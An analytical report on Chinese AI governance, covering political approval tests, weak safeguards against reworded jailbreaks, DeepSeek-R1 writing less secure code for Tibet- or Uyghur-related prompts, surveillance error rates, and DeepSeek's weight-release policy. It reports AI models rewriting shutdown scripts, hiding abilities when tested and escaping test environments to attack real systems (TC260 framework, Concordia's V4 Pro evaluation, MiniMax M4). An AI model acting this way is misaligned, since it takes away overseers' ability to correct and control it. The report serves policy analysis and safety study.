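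China's approval tests may help explain how a company can be strict about politics and still have weak safeguards. Bit Wise points out that the draft standard did not require red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into giving forbidden answers. The final version requires companies to monitor for attacks on their services, but its pass marks are still based on banks of prepared questions. A model that has learned to refuse direct requests may still answer disguised ones.

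Liu and colleagues found some support for this explanation. They used software to reword refused political requests, trying up to 64 times per request. How often a model refused at first was essentially unrelated to how well it resisted the rewording. Several Chinese models were among those that refused most often at first, but rewording overcame their refusals more easily than those of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These results are preliminary and concern political requests, so they only suggest how the models would respond to requests about weapons.

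Like DeepSeek's models, the Chinese model Kimi K3 has weak safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government institutes, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had weak security and no active defenders. The best American models were much more capable attackers, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards, so the study does not compare how readily each country's models would help a criminal.

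Moonshot's model was therefore willing to help with hacking even though the company operates under China's strict rules on political content. It is less clear whether DeepSeek has improved. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it reported on the model's capability and cost but not on its resistance to misuse. The 94% figure is for a 2025 model and may not apply to DeepSeek's newer ones.

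### Insecure code for Tibet

Political training might also damage a model's work on unrelated tasks. The best-known evidence comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks, combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet", and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 responses. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the code.

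When the prompt included no such description, 19% of R1's code had security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share with severe flaws rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of about 43%. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to less secure code.

CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. In some of these cases, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused in one sentence. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's online filters, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

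The Tibet figure is less striking than it looks, because the increase amounts to about 20 extra flawed pieces of code out of the 250 produced from each description. With 121 descriptions, a few gaps of that size would probably occur by chance. CrowdStrike reports that several triggers had statistically significant effects, but mentions no adjustment for testing so many. The more persuasive evidence is that the triggers it names are all subjects the Party considers sensitive. Another AI model graded the code, and it identified insecure code correctly 91% of the time in a sample that a person checked.

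CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code for these groups. It suggests the bad code could be a side effect known as emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave a certain way on one subject changes its behaviour on others. If R1 learned to treat "Uyghurs" as a negative word, it might write worse code whenever the word appeared. R1 could also have picked up such associations from ordinary text, without any political training. CrowdStrike did not have the information to tell these explanations apart, and its report includes no reply from DeepSeek.

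If political training is the cause, China's approval tests could make the problem worse. The standard's 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any filter removes forbidden content. Companies therefore have a reason to train political limits into the model, where they can affect other tasks and remain in every downloaded copy. R1 was released before the standard was final but after a draft was available. The prepared questions would probably not reveal such side effects, because they test a model's answers about sensitive subjects, not the quality of the software it writes for people connected with them. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

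## Errors in systems of control, and what repression can show about caution

China's standard for chatbots limits two opposite mistakes: answering a question the model should refuse, and refusing one it should answer. A system that looks for dangerous people makes similar mistakes. It can flag an innocent person as a threat (a false positive) or miss a real threat (a false negative). In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (April 2026), Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue that rulers who use such systems have to choose which mistake they would rather make.

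### Why most of the people flagged are innocent

A predictive system estimates how risky each person is, and someone has to decide how high the estimate must be before the police act. Lowering that threshold catches more real threats but also more innocent people.

When real threats are rare, most of the people a system flags can be innocent, even if the system is highly accurate. In a city of one million people with 100 real threats, a system that judges both threats and innocent people correctly 99% of the time would flag 99 of the threats and 1% of the 999,900 innocent people, or about 10,000. The police could try a stricter threshold that catches only 80% of threats but flags only 0.1% of innocent people.

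| | 99% accuracy | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats flagged | 99 | 80 |
| Real threats missed | 1 | 20 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flagged people who are real threats | About 1% | About 7% |

The stricter threshold cuts false alarms by nine-tenths, but 20 threats go unnoticed and more than nine in ten of the people flagged are still innocent. Officers could check every alert by hand before acting, which would prevent some wrongful arrests but use up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

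Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better technology cannot remove this problem, because threats will stay rare, people will change their habits once they learn what the system looks for, and local officials and suppliers will keep distorting the data. They accept that AI is good at finding a person the police already suspect, for instance by matching a face to a photograph on file.

No system will be perfect, but a better one can reduce both kinds of error at once. If it still caught 99 of the 100 threats and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, the police would have about 100 false alarms instead of 10,000. Many rulers could accept that. It is more doubtful that they could ever build such a system, or know that they had, since police who detain people for what they might do never find out whether those people would have done it.

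### Health codes and the Henan bank depositors

Anastasopoulos and Lian call what they think happens next "threshold whiplash." Beijing judges local officials on stability, so they set a low threshold. Anger builds among the people caught by it until Beijing abruptly loosens the policy and uses propaganda to repair the damage.

One example is the health code, a phone app that China used during the pandemic to give each person a green, yellow or red code. People with a red code had to quarantine and could not freely use public transport or enter public places. The system sent some people into quarantine by mistake, and they had no workable way to appeal.

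In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. In June, depositors who travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money found that their health codes had turned red. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that investigators counted 1,317 customers with red codes, 871 of whom were outside the province. Two city officials, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, had decided to turn the codes red, and three other people had carried out the decision.

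The investigation took less than a week. Feng lost his Party and government posts, the authorities demoted Zhang, and the other three received demerits. But the punishments were only internal, and the investigators did not explain how the officials obtained the banks' customer records, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*.

Three weeks later it happened again. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that nine depositors said their codes had turned red even though they had not left home. One of them said about 400 depositors had been planning to go to Zhengzhou that day. The city blamed "technical issues" during a system upgrade. A commentary in the People's Daily called for severe punishment.

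The Henan case is better evidence of how easily officials can repurpose a tool than of the threshold problem. The codes turned red because officials changed them on purpose, not because the system misclassified anyone, and no threshold would have prevented that.

The case also shows that the authorities can correct an abuse quickly. The victims lived in many provinces, and national news coverage favored them. The culprits were city officials who had acted "without authorization", so punishing them did not call any of Xi's policies into question.

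### The end of zero-COVID

Zero-COVID was Xi's own policy, and it was much harder to correct. In March 2022, as the highly infectious Omicron variant spread, Xi told the Standing Committee that "perseverance is victory". In May he ordered officials to fight any words or actions that questioned the policy. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, argues that this made even sensible preparations dangerous. An official who stocked up on fever medicine or added hospital beds might have seemed to doubt Xi.

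The Standing Committee first relaxed some of the rules on 10 November, less than three weeks after the Party Congress. Protests broke out in several cities at the end of the month. The China scholar Patricia Thornton describes the protesters as an unusual mixture of urban workers, middle-class residents and students, with support from Chinese people abroad. On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions.

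Why the leadership abandoned zero-COVID is disputed. Pei puts most weight on the economic cost, Omicron and the end of the Congress, before which the leadership had not wanted to risk an outbreak. By November, manufacturing had shrunk for four months in a row. In Pei's account, the protests mainly turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. Pei thinks Xi made the decision at an unannounced meeting on 27 November. Part of the evidence is that the People's Daily promised to maintain zero-COVID that day but did not mention it the next.

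Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a Party newspaper, gave the protests more weight, calling them a major political factor, according to the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*. Others doubt that Beijing fully controlled the exit from zero-Covid. ChinaSource's *The Collapse of Zero-COVID* summarises Zhuoran Li's argument that local officials took vague new instructions as permission to reopen, leaving Beijing little choice but to accept it.

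The episode only partly fits the idea of threshold whiplash. Policy did swing abruptly, and people were angry about arbitrary restrictions. But by late 2022 infections were no longer rare, and the system was struggling more with the number of real cases than with false alarms. The government also continued its political surveillance as it lifted lockdowns and other health rules, tracking down and detaining some of the protesters.

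Many people died when China ended its zero-COVID policy. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews four national studies, which estimate 0.71 to 1.87 million more deaths than normal that winter. Officials reported about 81,000 deaths from COVID-19, counting only deaths in hospitals. All four estimates are rough, because the researchers had no access to national death records and relied on a survey, obituaries or internet searches. Still, even the lowest estimate is almost nine times the official figure.

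### Errors in Xinjiang

The authorities in Xinjiang accepted an enormous number of false positives for years. The Xinjiang Party Committee's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), a leaked internal document, reports that the IJOP, the police data system described earlier, flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", arrested 706 as criminal suspects and put 2,096 under preventive surveillance. They listed another 5,508 as people they could not detain for the time being.

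Those four groups make up 98% of everyone flagged. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concludes that officials thought almost everyone the system flagged was worth detaining. That is slightly overstated, since surveillance is not detention, but there is little sign that the checks cleared people.

The same bulletin lists problems with the data. Some of the people flagged had moved away, and some were dead and other people were using their identity documents. The authorities called people who were hard to trace "risks within risks" rather than treating these problems as a reason to doubt the system. Zhu Hailun, a senior security official, wrote on the document that prefectures should step up their investigations.

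Another leaked document from a few days later, the Xinjiang Party Committee's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), reports that the system had examined nearly 1.87 million Uyghur users of a file-sharing app and picked out 40,557. Officials had to investigate each of them and report within three days. If they could not rule out suspicion, they had to send the person to "concentrated training". Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) records that one man on the Aksu list was sent to a camp on that ground.

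By 2018 more than 12% of adults in one Xinjiang county were in camps, prisons or other detention, according to police spreadsheets that the researcher Adrian Zenz analysed for ChinaFile. Zenz also obtained the transcript of a speech that June by the minister of public security, who said that Xi had learned Xinjiang's prisons were running out of room and had ordered more staff, space and money.

The Party punished officials who held back. In March 2018 it expelled two county leaders, Wang Yongzhi and Gu Wensheng, for "violations of discipline". *The "Xinjiang Papers"* (Tobin, 2022) describes how officials across Xinjiang then had to study Wang's failure to "round up all those who should be rounded up".

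The calibration problem is therefore a dilemma only for a ruler who is harmed by both kinds of error. In Xinjiang, false positives harmed the detainees and their families, while an official who missed a real attacker, or merely seemed lenient, could lose his career. Unsurprisingly, officials kept the threshold low. Visible policing had eased by 2022, and the authorities released some detainees while sending many others to prison. Zenz attributes these changes to the end of a five-year plan, and there is little sign that a public backlash forced them.

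The state did suffer some harm, because its own staff could not keep up. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) describes how rulers can use surveillance to identify whom to pursue but still need people to do the pursuing, and those people can shirk or disobey. The officials who cleared alerts with made-up answers are an example. In Xinjiang, such shirking seems to have made the data worse without ending the campaign.

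### From repression to AI risk

A government's treatment of its own citizens in this way is evidence that it would also be reckless with advanced AI only to the extent that the two cases are similar.

The state accepted grave harm to people in Xinjiang, and much of that harm was intended. Officials wanted to detain people for praying or travelling, and the system helped them do it. That is different from failing to notice that a machine is unsafe, and a state that harms people deliberately may still take great care to prevent accidents.

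The people harmed in Xinjiang also had very little power. The authorities responded faster to the Henan depositors, whose complaints reached the national news. An AI failure that emptied bank accounts in Shanghai or cut off Beijing's electricity would hurt people whose anger the Party takes seriously, so Xinjiang may be a poor guide to how it would guard against such a failure. But the end of zero-COVID suggests that this argument has limits. At least hundreds of thousands of people died, in every part of the country, yet the leadership survived comfortably and by February 2023 was calling the exit a miracle.

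Loss of control over AI differs from both cases because, as Tegmark argues, it would endanger the rulers too. Even a leadership that cared only about itself would have a strong reason to prevent it, if it saw the danger in time. The repression in Xinjiang doesn't show whether China's leadership would see that danger in time.

What follows is therefore different for each kind of caution.

| Kind of caution | What repression supports | What does not follow |
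|---|---|---|
| Political caution | The Party will spend heavily and accept many false alarms to prevent threats to its rule | That it will recognise an AI system as such a threat |
| Caution about people | The state takes little care when those harmed cannot protest or embarrass it | That it will take equally little care with everyone |
| Caution about catastrophe | The leadership may tolerate mass harm that leaves its rule secure | That it would gamble on losing control of AI |

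The threshold argument also applies to tests of AI models, but there officials have reason to be lenient. A regulator that wrongly judges a model dangerous delays a product and angers a company, its investors and the city that subsidised it. If the regulator passes a dangerous model, the harm may come much later and fall on people who had no say. The same incentives that led officials to tolerate false alarms about Uyghurs could therefore make them quite unwilling to tolerate false alarms about a celebrated Chinese model.

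### What changed as power became more personal

Repression provides evidence about the leadership's values, its competence, how fast it deploys technology and whether it corrects mistakes. Xi's personal power seems to have affected some of these more than others.

The clearest change from Hu to Xi is in values, at least regarding Uyghurs, whom Xi treated far more harshly. Yet under zero-COVID, Xi also put preventing deaths ahead of economic growth. His record shows that how much he values human life depends heavily on whose life it is and on what else he wants at the time.

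The evidence on competence is mixed. Police lists in Xinjiang included dead people, but the same state had the technical ability to run health codes for more than a billion people. Its worst failure was ending zero-COVID without enough medicine or hospital beds. Pei attributes this to officials' fear of contradicting Xi's signals, and here personal power probably did make the government less competent. Xi had made it disloyal to plan for the failure of his policy. Safety planning for advanced AI is largely planning for failure, so a similar taboo around a favoured AI project would be dangerous.

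Speed is the hardest to connect to Xi. Police forces bought surveillance technology quickly under him, but they might have done the same under Hu. Their haste is also weak evidence about frontier models, which companies build and release for commercial reasons.

Willingness to correct mistakes matters most for AI, and it seems to depend on whose mistake it is. Tobin writes that under Hu the Standing Committee allowed frank private discussion between factions, and that Xi's purges have since constrained it. Outsiders know little about those meetings under either leader, so the contrast is plausible but unproven. The public record also suggests that Xi's own policies are harder to correct. Zhengzhou officials who misused the health code lost their posts within days, while zero-COVID lasted until Xi himself gave it up. Xi has called his Xinjiang policy "completely correct", according to RUSI's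 *Peering into China's Decision-Making*, and the officials who lost their posts there were the ones who had been too lenient. If a company or a city government created a dangerous AI system, Beijing might well shut it down as quickly as it punished the Zhengzhou officials. Officials would find it much harder to stop a system that Xi had publicly made his own.

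## What China has done about the risks of its most capable models

So far, Beijing has responded to the dangers of its best AI models mostly with guidance, drafts and diplomatic promises, though it could probably shut down a dangerous model as quickly as it punished the officials in Zhengzhou. Companies must pass largely political tests before offering a chatbot to the public, but they seem mostly to decide for themselves whether a model is too dangerous to release.

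| Measure | Who began it | Does it bind anyone? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025), updated as 3.0 (September 2026) | Standards bodies under the CAC | No, but officials may turn parts of it into standards | Everything from political content to loss of control |
| AI guardrails with the United States (from May 2026) | The two governments | Only as a political promise | Serious incidents and misunderstandings |
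| Safety benchmark for large models (July 2026) | State-backed bodies | Not yet | Unsafe models |
| Talks on limiting foreign access to top models (July 2026) | Officials | No | Keeping technology from rivals, and perhaps misuse |
| Call for a risk-control system (September 2026) | The minister of state security | No | Threats to the Party |
| Export controls on AI technologies (October 2026) | The commerce ministry | Partly, since exporters must register while the list is a draft | Keeping technology from rivals, and misuse |
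| DeepSeek's risk policy (December 2026) | The company | Only DeepSeek | Catastrophic risks |

### Guidance from the standards committee

Two bodies under the CAC, the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) and China's computer emergency response centre, issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Alibaba, Huawei and several universities and laboratories took part. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the framework as a useful sign of what Chinese policy experts think and which standards may follow.

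The framework covers nearly 30 risks, and political content is still prominent among them. But it goes much further on catastrophic risks than the 2024 version did. It warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advises developers to keep such material out of training data. To guard against loss of control, it calls for people to keep the final say and for "circuit breakers" in extreme situations. It also warns that criminals could adapt open-weight models, a danger no authoritative Chinese document had discussed before, but recommends only that developers assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another.

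Guidance of this kind matters in China because officials often turn it into standards. Four months after the first framework, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Standards for catastrophic risks have progressed more slowly. The chatbot standard that came into force in November 2025 requires no test questions about weapons, although the framework had warned about weapons two months earlier.

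TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is blunter, warning in its preface that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may be unable to foresee or control where this leads. It describes models that rewrote the scripts meant to shut them down, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test and into real systems outside it. TC260 attributes these examples to industry reports. The last closely resembles the break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), so foreign disclosures seem to reach the people who write Chinese guidance.

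The same document calls innovation the "first priority". Among the security risks of AI, it also lists countries' use of export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. This is a complaint about American policy, and testing models more carefully would not address it.

Version 3.0 gives companies the main responsibility for safety, while the government writes rules, sets standards and monitors. Officials admit the monitoring is incomplete. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the CAC, says China urgently needs regular professional testing of models' safeguards. Another official describes a system in which companies assess themselves, outside experts verify the results and regulators make spot checks. The safety benchmark begun in July 2026 could give companies, experts and regulators a common test, but companies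 could ignore poor scores unless regulators required them to pass.

China has people who could work on these risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has drawn up "yellow lines" and "red lines" for frontier models, Concordia AI tests models for dangerous abilities, and the science ministry has helped issue trial rules on research ethics. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) finds that this community has far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. SCSP, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is an American think tank concerned with competition with China, but its finding is consistent with the record of China's standards.

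### State security and export controls

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in a journal affiliated with the CAC. As SCSP recounts, Chen named six categories of risk, starting with political security. He feared that hostile forces would use fake recordings and automated accounts to turn people against one another, and that a convincing forgery of a senior leader could set off unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more domestic technology, but not for slower development.

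This is almost purely political caution. A monitoring system built to Chen's design might still catch other dangers, such as an AI-powered attack on a power grid. But the people running it would mainly be looking for threats to the Party, and an unreleased model that behaves strangely in a laboratory poses no obvious threat to the Party.

The export controls are also hard to interpret, because a rule that keeps technology in China can look like a safety measure. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that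 companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

These controls would do more to keep valuable techniques from foreign competitors than to prevent a catastrophe, although they might incidentally make some misuse harder. A measure meant to prevent a catastrophe would probably restrict the most dangerous uses wherever they occur, and these controls mostly do not. They would cover a company that deploys a restricted model abroad, but not foreigners who use the same model through a website or an app. They exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and they offer simpler licences for open-source exports, even though open-weight models are the easiest kind to misuse. They also leave companies free to use the same technologies inside China.

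The July talks on limiting foreign access to China's top models have the same ambiguity. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that month that policy analysts thought the rules might soon change, because models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were rapidly catching up with the frontier. Nine days later Xi publicly encouraged open source, and Chinese companies have kept releasing open models. If officials eventually close them to foreigners, the reasons they give will matter less than whether they also require safeguards for users at home.

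### Guardrails agreed with Washington

China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to pursue guardrails for AI, and the dialogue and incident channel from the September summit made these more specific. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI".

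Treasury Secretary Bessent said before the November summit that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be useful to China, whose own officials say that its testing needs work. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that, as late as 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel can also carry only what each government knows, and Chinese rules do not clearly require a company to report an alarming test result to anyone.

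Neither government promised to slow down. Trump wrote before the September talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that developers coordinate their pace. SCSP reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and that Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Beijing had some reason to be suspicious, because a slowdown could preserve an American lead. Still, the ministry rejected one of the more direct ways to gain time to ensure that AI stays under human control, which Xi asked for in Washington the same month.

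### DeepSeek's rules for releasing its weights

The most specific Chinese commitment on catastrophic risk comes from a company, DeepSeek, which published a summary of its policy on "systemic risk" on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the company will sort each unreleased model into one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models.

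| Tier | How the model compares | What must happen before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but short of the leading closed models | DeepSeek analyses the model against its red lines and reduces the risks, and a new ethics committee approves |
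| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | The committee approves, and written records document a sufficient safety margin |

DeepSeek's red lines mark levels of risk it will not accept. The safety margin is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after the company adds protections. If that risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to Phoenix's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

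TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek makes the comparison separately for each kind of risk. An average score would miss a new model that is mediocre overall but has as much knowledge of dangerous biology as the best closed model. Under the policy, that model counts as L3 for biology, and its weights stay private unless DeepSeek can document the margin.

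Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, the policy also requires separate approval to publish a model's weights, beyond approval to offer it online. DeepSeek must test every candidate for open release without the filters on its servers, since those filters do not come with a download. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that the teams that evaluate safety must be independent of those that manage releases, and that each new model's published documentation must state which risks the company assessed and why it went ahead.

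One weakness is the comparison with other companies. If a rival published an open model that was very good at hacking, DeepSeek could place a slightly weaker one in L1 and skip the committee, though the ordinary safety assessment would still apply. The weaker model may add little to what criminals can already do, but the rival's model might have strong safeguards that DeepSeek's lacks. As the best open models improve, the abilities that count as L1 will also become more dangerous.

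DeepSeek also makes the final judgement itself. The committee must have at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and outside experts are invited only when necessary. It relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins. Outsiders could therefore find it hard to tell whether a decision was made carefully or for convenience.

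### What the outside tests suggest

A week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published an evaluation of the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change the findings. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the model's dangerous abilities are below those of the best closed and the best open-weight models in all five areas tested.

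If DeepSeek's own comparisons agreed, V4 Pro would fall into L1 everywhere, and the new committee would not have to approve the release of its weights. Yet the evaluation found that, without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. Determined attempts to get around its safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Concordia AI concludes that a less capable model is not necessarily safer to release. A policy whose strictest requirements depend on capability could miss this.

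The shutdown result needs careful interpretation because the model often recognised this kind of test. Concordia AI found V4 Pro substantially safer than the version released in April and, with guardrails on, at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. DeepSeek's poor results in the 2025 American tests are therefore out of date for people who use its guarded service, but perhaps only partly out of date for those who download its models.

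### Where DeepSeek's policy came from

Scientific advice is the clearest influence on DeepSeek's policy, in which the company refers to categories of red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek had reportedly tested its models for frontier risks well before the policy, without publishing the results.

State pressure is plausible but harder to show. In September, TC260 had made companies chiefly responsible for safety and warned that open models cannot be repaired after release, which is the problem DeepSeek's policy addresses. The name of the company's "AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee" also resembles the wording of the state's rules on research ethics. A company as closely watched as DeepSeek would hardly publish such a policy against the government's wishes. But the published accounts mention no order from Beijing and no role for a regulator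 in deciding on a release.

Foreign laboratories probably had a general influence on DeepSeek's policy. Zhipu had signed an international set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, alongside Western companies, and other Chinese developers later joined a domestic pledge, so the idea of setting limits in advance was familiar. DeepSeek published its policy three days after Anthropic announced a delay to its next model, but it can hardly have planned the committee, tiers and tests in that time. DeepSeek may also have had foreign regulators and customers in mind, since "systemic risk" is the European Union's legal term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models.

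### Whether anyone has stopped a model

There is no well-known case of Beijing delaying or stopping a frontier model because it might cause a catastrophe, though officials could have given such an order privately. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has the power to block the release of weights but allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. He infers that officials did not consider these releases an unacceptable risk. Alternatively, no official with the authority to intervene may have assessed the models in time.

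Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict open releases. Anyone who used an open model to organise against the Party would still have to reach people on platforms that check identities and monitor posts, and running the largest models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets are more likely to prompt restrictions. When he wrote in August 2026, British and American testers had judged the best Chinese models to be well behind the American ones at such attacks, so Beijing was not necessarily being careless if it allowed the Chinese models to be released.

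That reasoning may already be out of date. The Chinese company MiniMax said that its new model, M4, had found many serious and previously unknown flaws in widely used software, escaped its test environment, and attacked the company's own systems. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax left some of M4's abilities out of the public version and would offer them only to a limited set of approved research institutions in China. The Global Times, which published the article, had reason to present Chinese companies as responsible. Even so, a company gives something up when it withholds an ability. The decision reduces the risk, but it also keeps an advantage in China, because the approved institutions are all domestic.

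Two American companies went further than DeepSeek in November 2026 by slowing the training of models. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu Xiaojie, 2026) discusses these decisions alongside DeepSeek's policy. The policy's tiers determine whether DeepSeek may publish a finished model, but do not require it to stop building one.

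The contrast is weak evidence about the two governments, since neither ordered these steps. The American delays may also have been small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The American companies also have a stronger reason to pause, because they usually encounter new dangers first. Liu writes that it is still unclear whether companies will strictly keep their self-imposed safety promises, especially when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek has not yet faced that conflict under its new policy.

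### Where the leadership has used its power

Xi's government has acted firmly on AI when the Party's control or the country's advantage was at stake. It requires political testing of chatbots, undid Meta's purchase of Manus and has drafted export controls. On catastrophic risk, it has issued warnings, sponsored guidance and opened talks with Washington, but it has mostly let companies decide whether to publish their models' weights. A lack of power is unlikely to explain the difference, since stopping a handful of companies from publishing weights would be far easier than controlling what hundreds of millions of people write online.

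The leadership has meanwhile set firm targets for adopting AI quickly: under the "AI+" plan, more than 70% of the relevant users are to adopt AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The planning commission and the industry ministry are central to carrying out the plan, and local officials want to show progress. China has no comparable national target for testing dangerous models. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks "in both rhetoric and practice", though the rhetoric has since become more balanced.

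A collective leadership might well have made the same choices, because it too would have wanted growth and seen the gap between Chinese and American models. The record does count against the strongest claim for concentrated power, that a supreme leader will use his freedom to halt dangerous work. Xi has had that freedom throughout, though he may not have seen a Chinese model that he thought dangerous enough to halt. DeepSeek's first L3 model would be a better test, because the company's committee would have to decide whether to hold back the kind of achievement that Beijing has encouraged for a decade.

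## Loyalty, the armed forces and personal control of AI

AI that could do the work of soldiers and police would matter more personally to Xi than a chatbot does, because his power depends on people who might stop obeying him. Soldiers can refuse to fire, police can warn the people they have orders to arrest, and officials can stall or conspire. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best army units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. Other commanders carried out the order, but the protesters might have been saved if several had refused. A military court later sent Xu to prison.

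Every ruler has this loyalty problem. AI that replaced these people and obeyed every order would solve it and also remove a check on the ruler that exists even in harsh dictatorships.

### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

A ruler who fears his own generals has a motive to deploy AI in the army and police early, before the generals can act against him. When armed drones and automated police posts replace people, fewer people are left who could refuse an order.

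But the same ruler also has a motive to wait. The system might fail in a crisis, a foreign intelligence service might take it over, or its engineers might have kept a hidden way to command it. Someone with secret control of an automated force may need almost no accomplices to act against the ruler, whereas a general has to recruit other officers, any of whom may report the plot.

Which motive is stronger probably depends on what the AI is used for. If a system that monitors officers wrongly flags a loyal colonel, the colonel suffers and the ruler loses little, but if a system that controls weapons goes wrong, the ruler may be among the victims. An insecure ruler would therefore probably adopt AI quickly for surveillance and advice, but slowly for the command of armed force.

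### Xi's purges of the high command

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), serve the Communist Party, not the state. Mao's principle that the Party commands the gun still applies, and political officers serve alongside commanders to enforce it. Under the "Chairman Responsibility System", Xi has the final say as chairman of the Central Military Commission.

Xi has nevertheless turned against most of the generals he chose. Of the six he appointed to the commission in 2022, only one remains. The most important of those removed was Zhang Youxia, the commission's vice-chairman and once a close ally of Xi. The defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff, in January 2026. Both lost their seats on the state commission in August, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).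 In September the Party expelled them for alleged disloyalty, corruption and dereliction of duty, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026).

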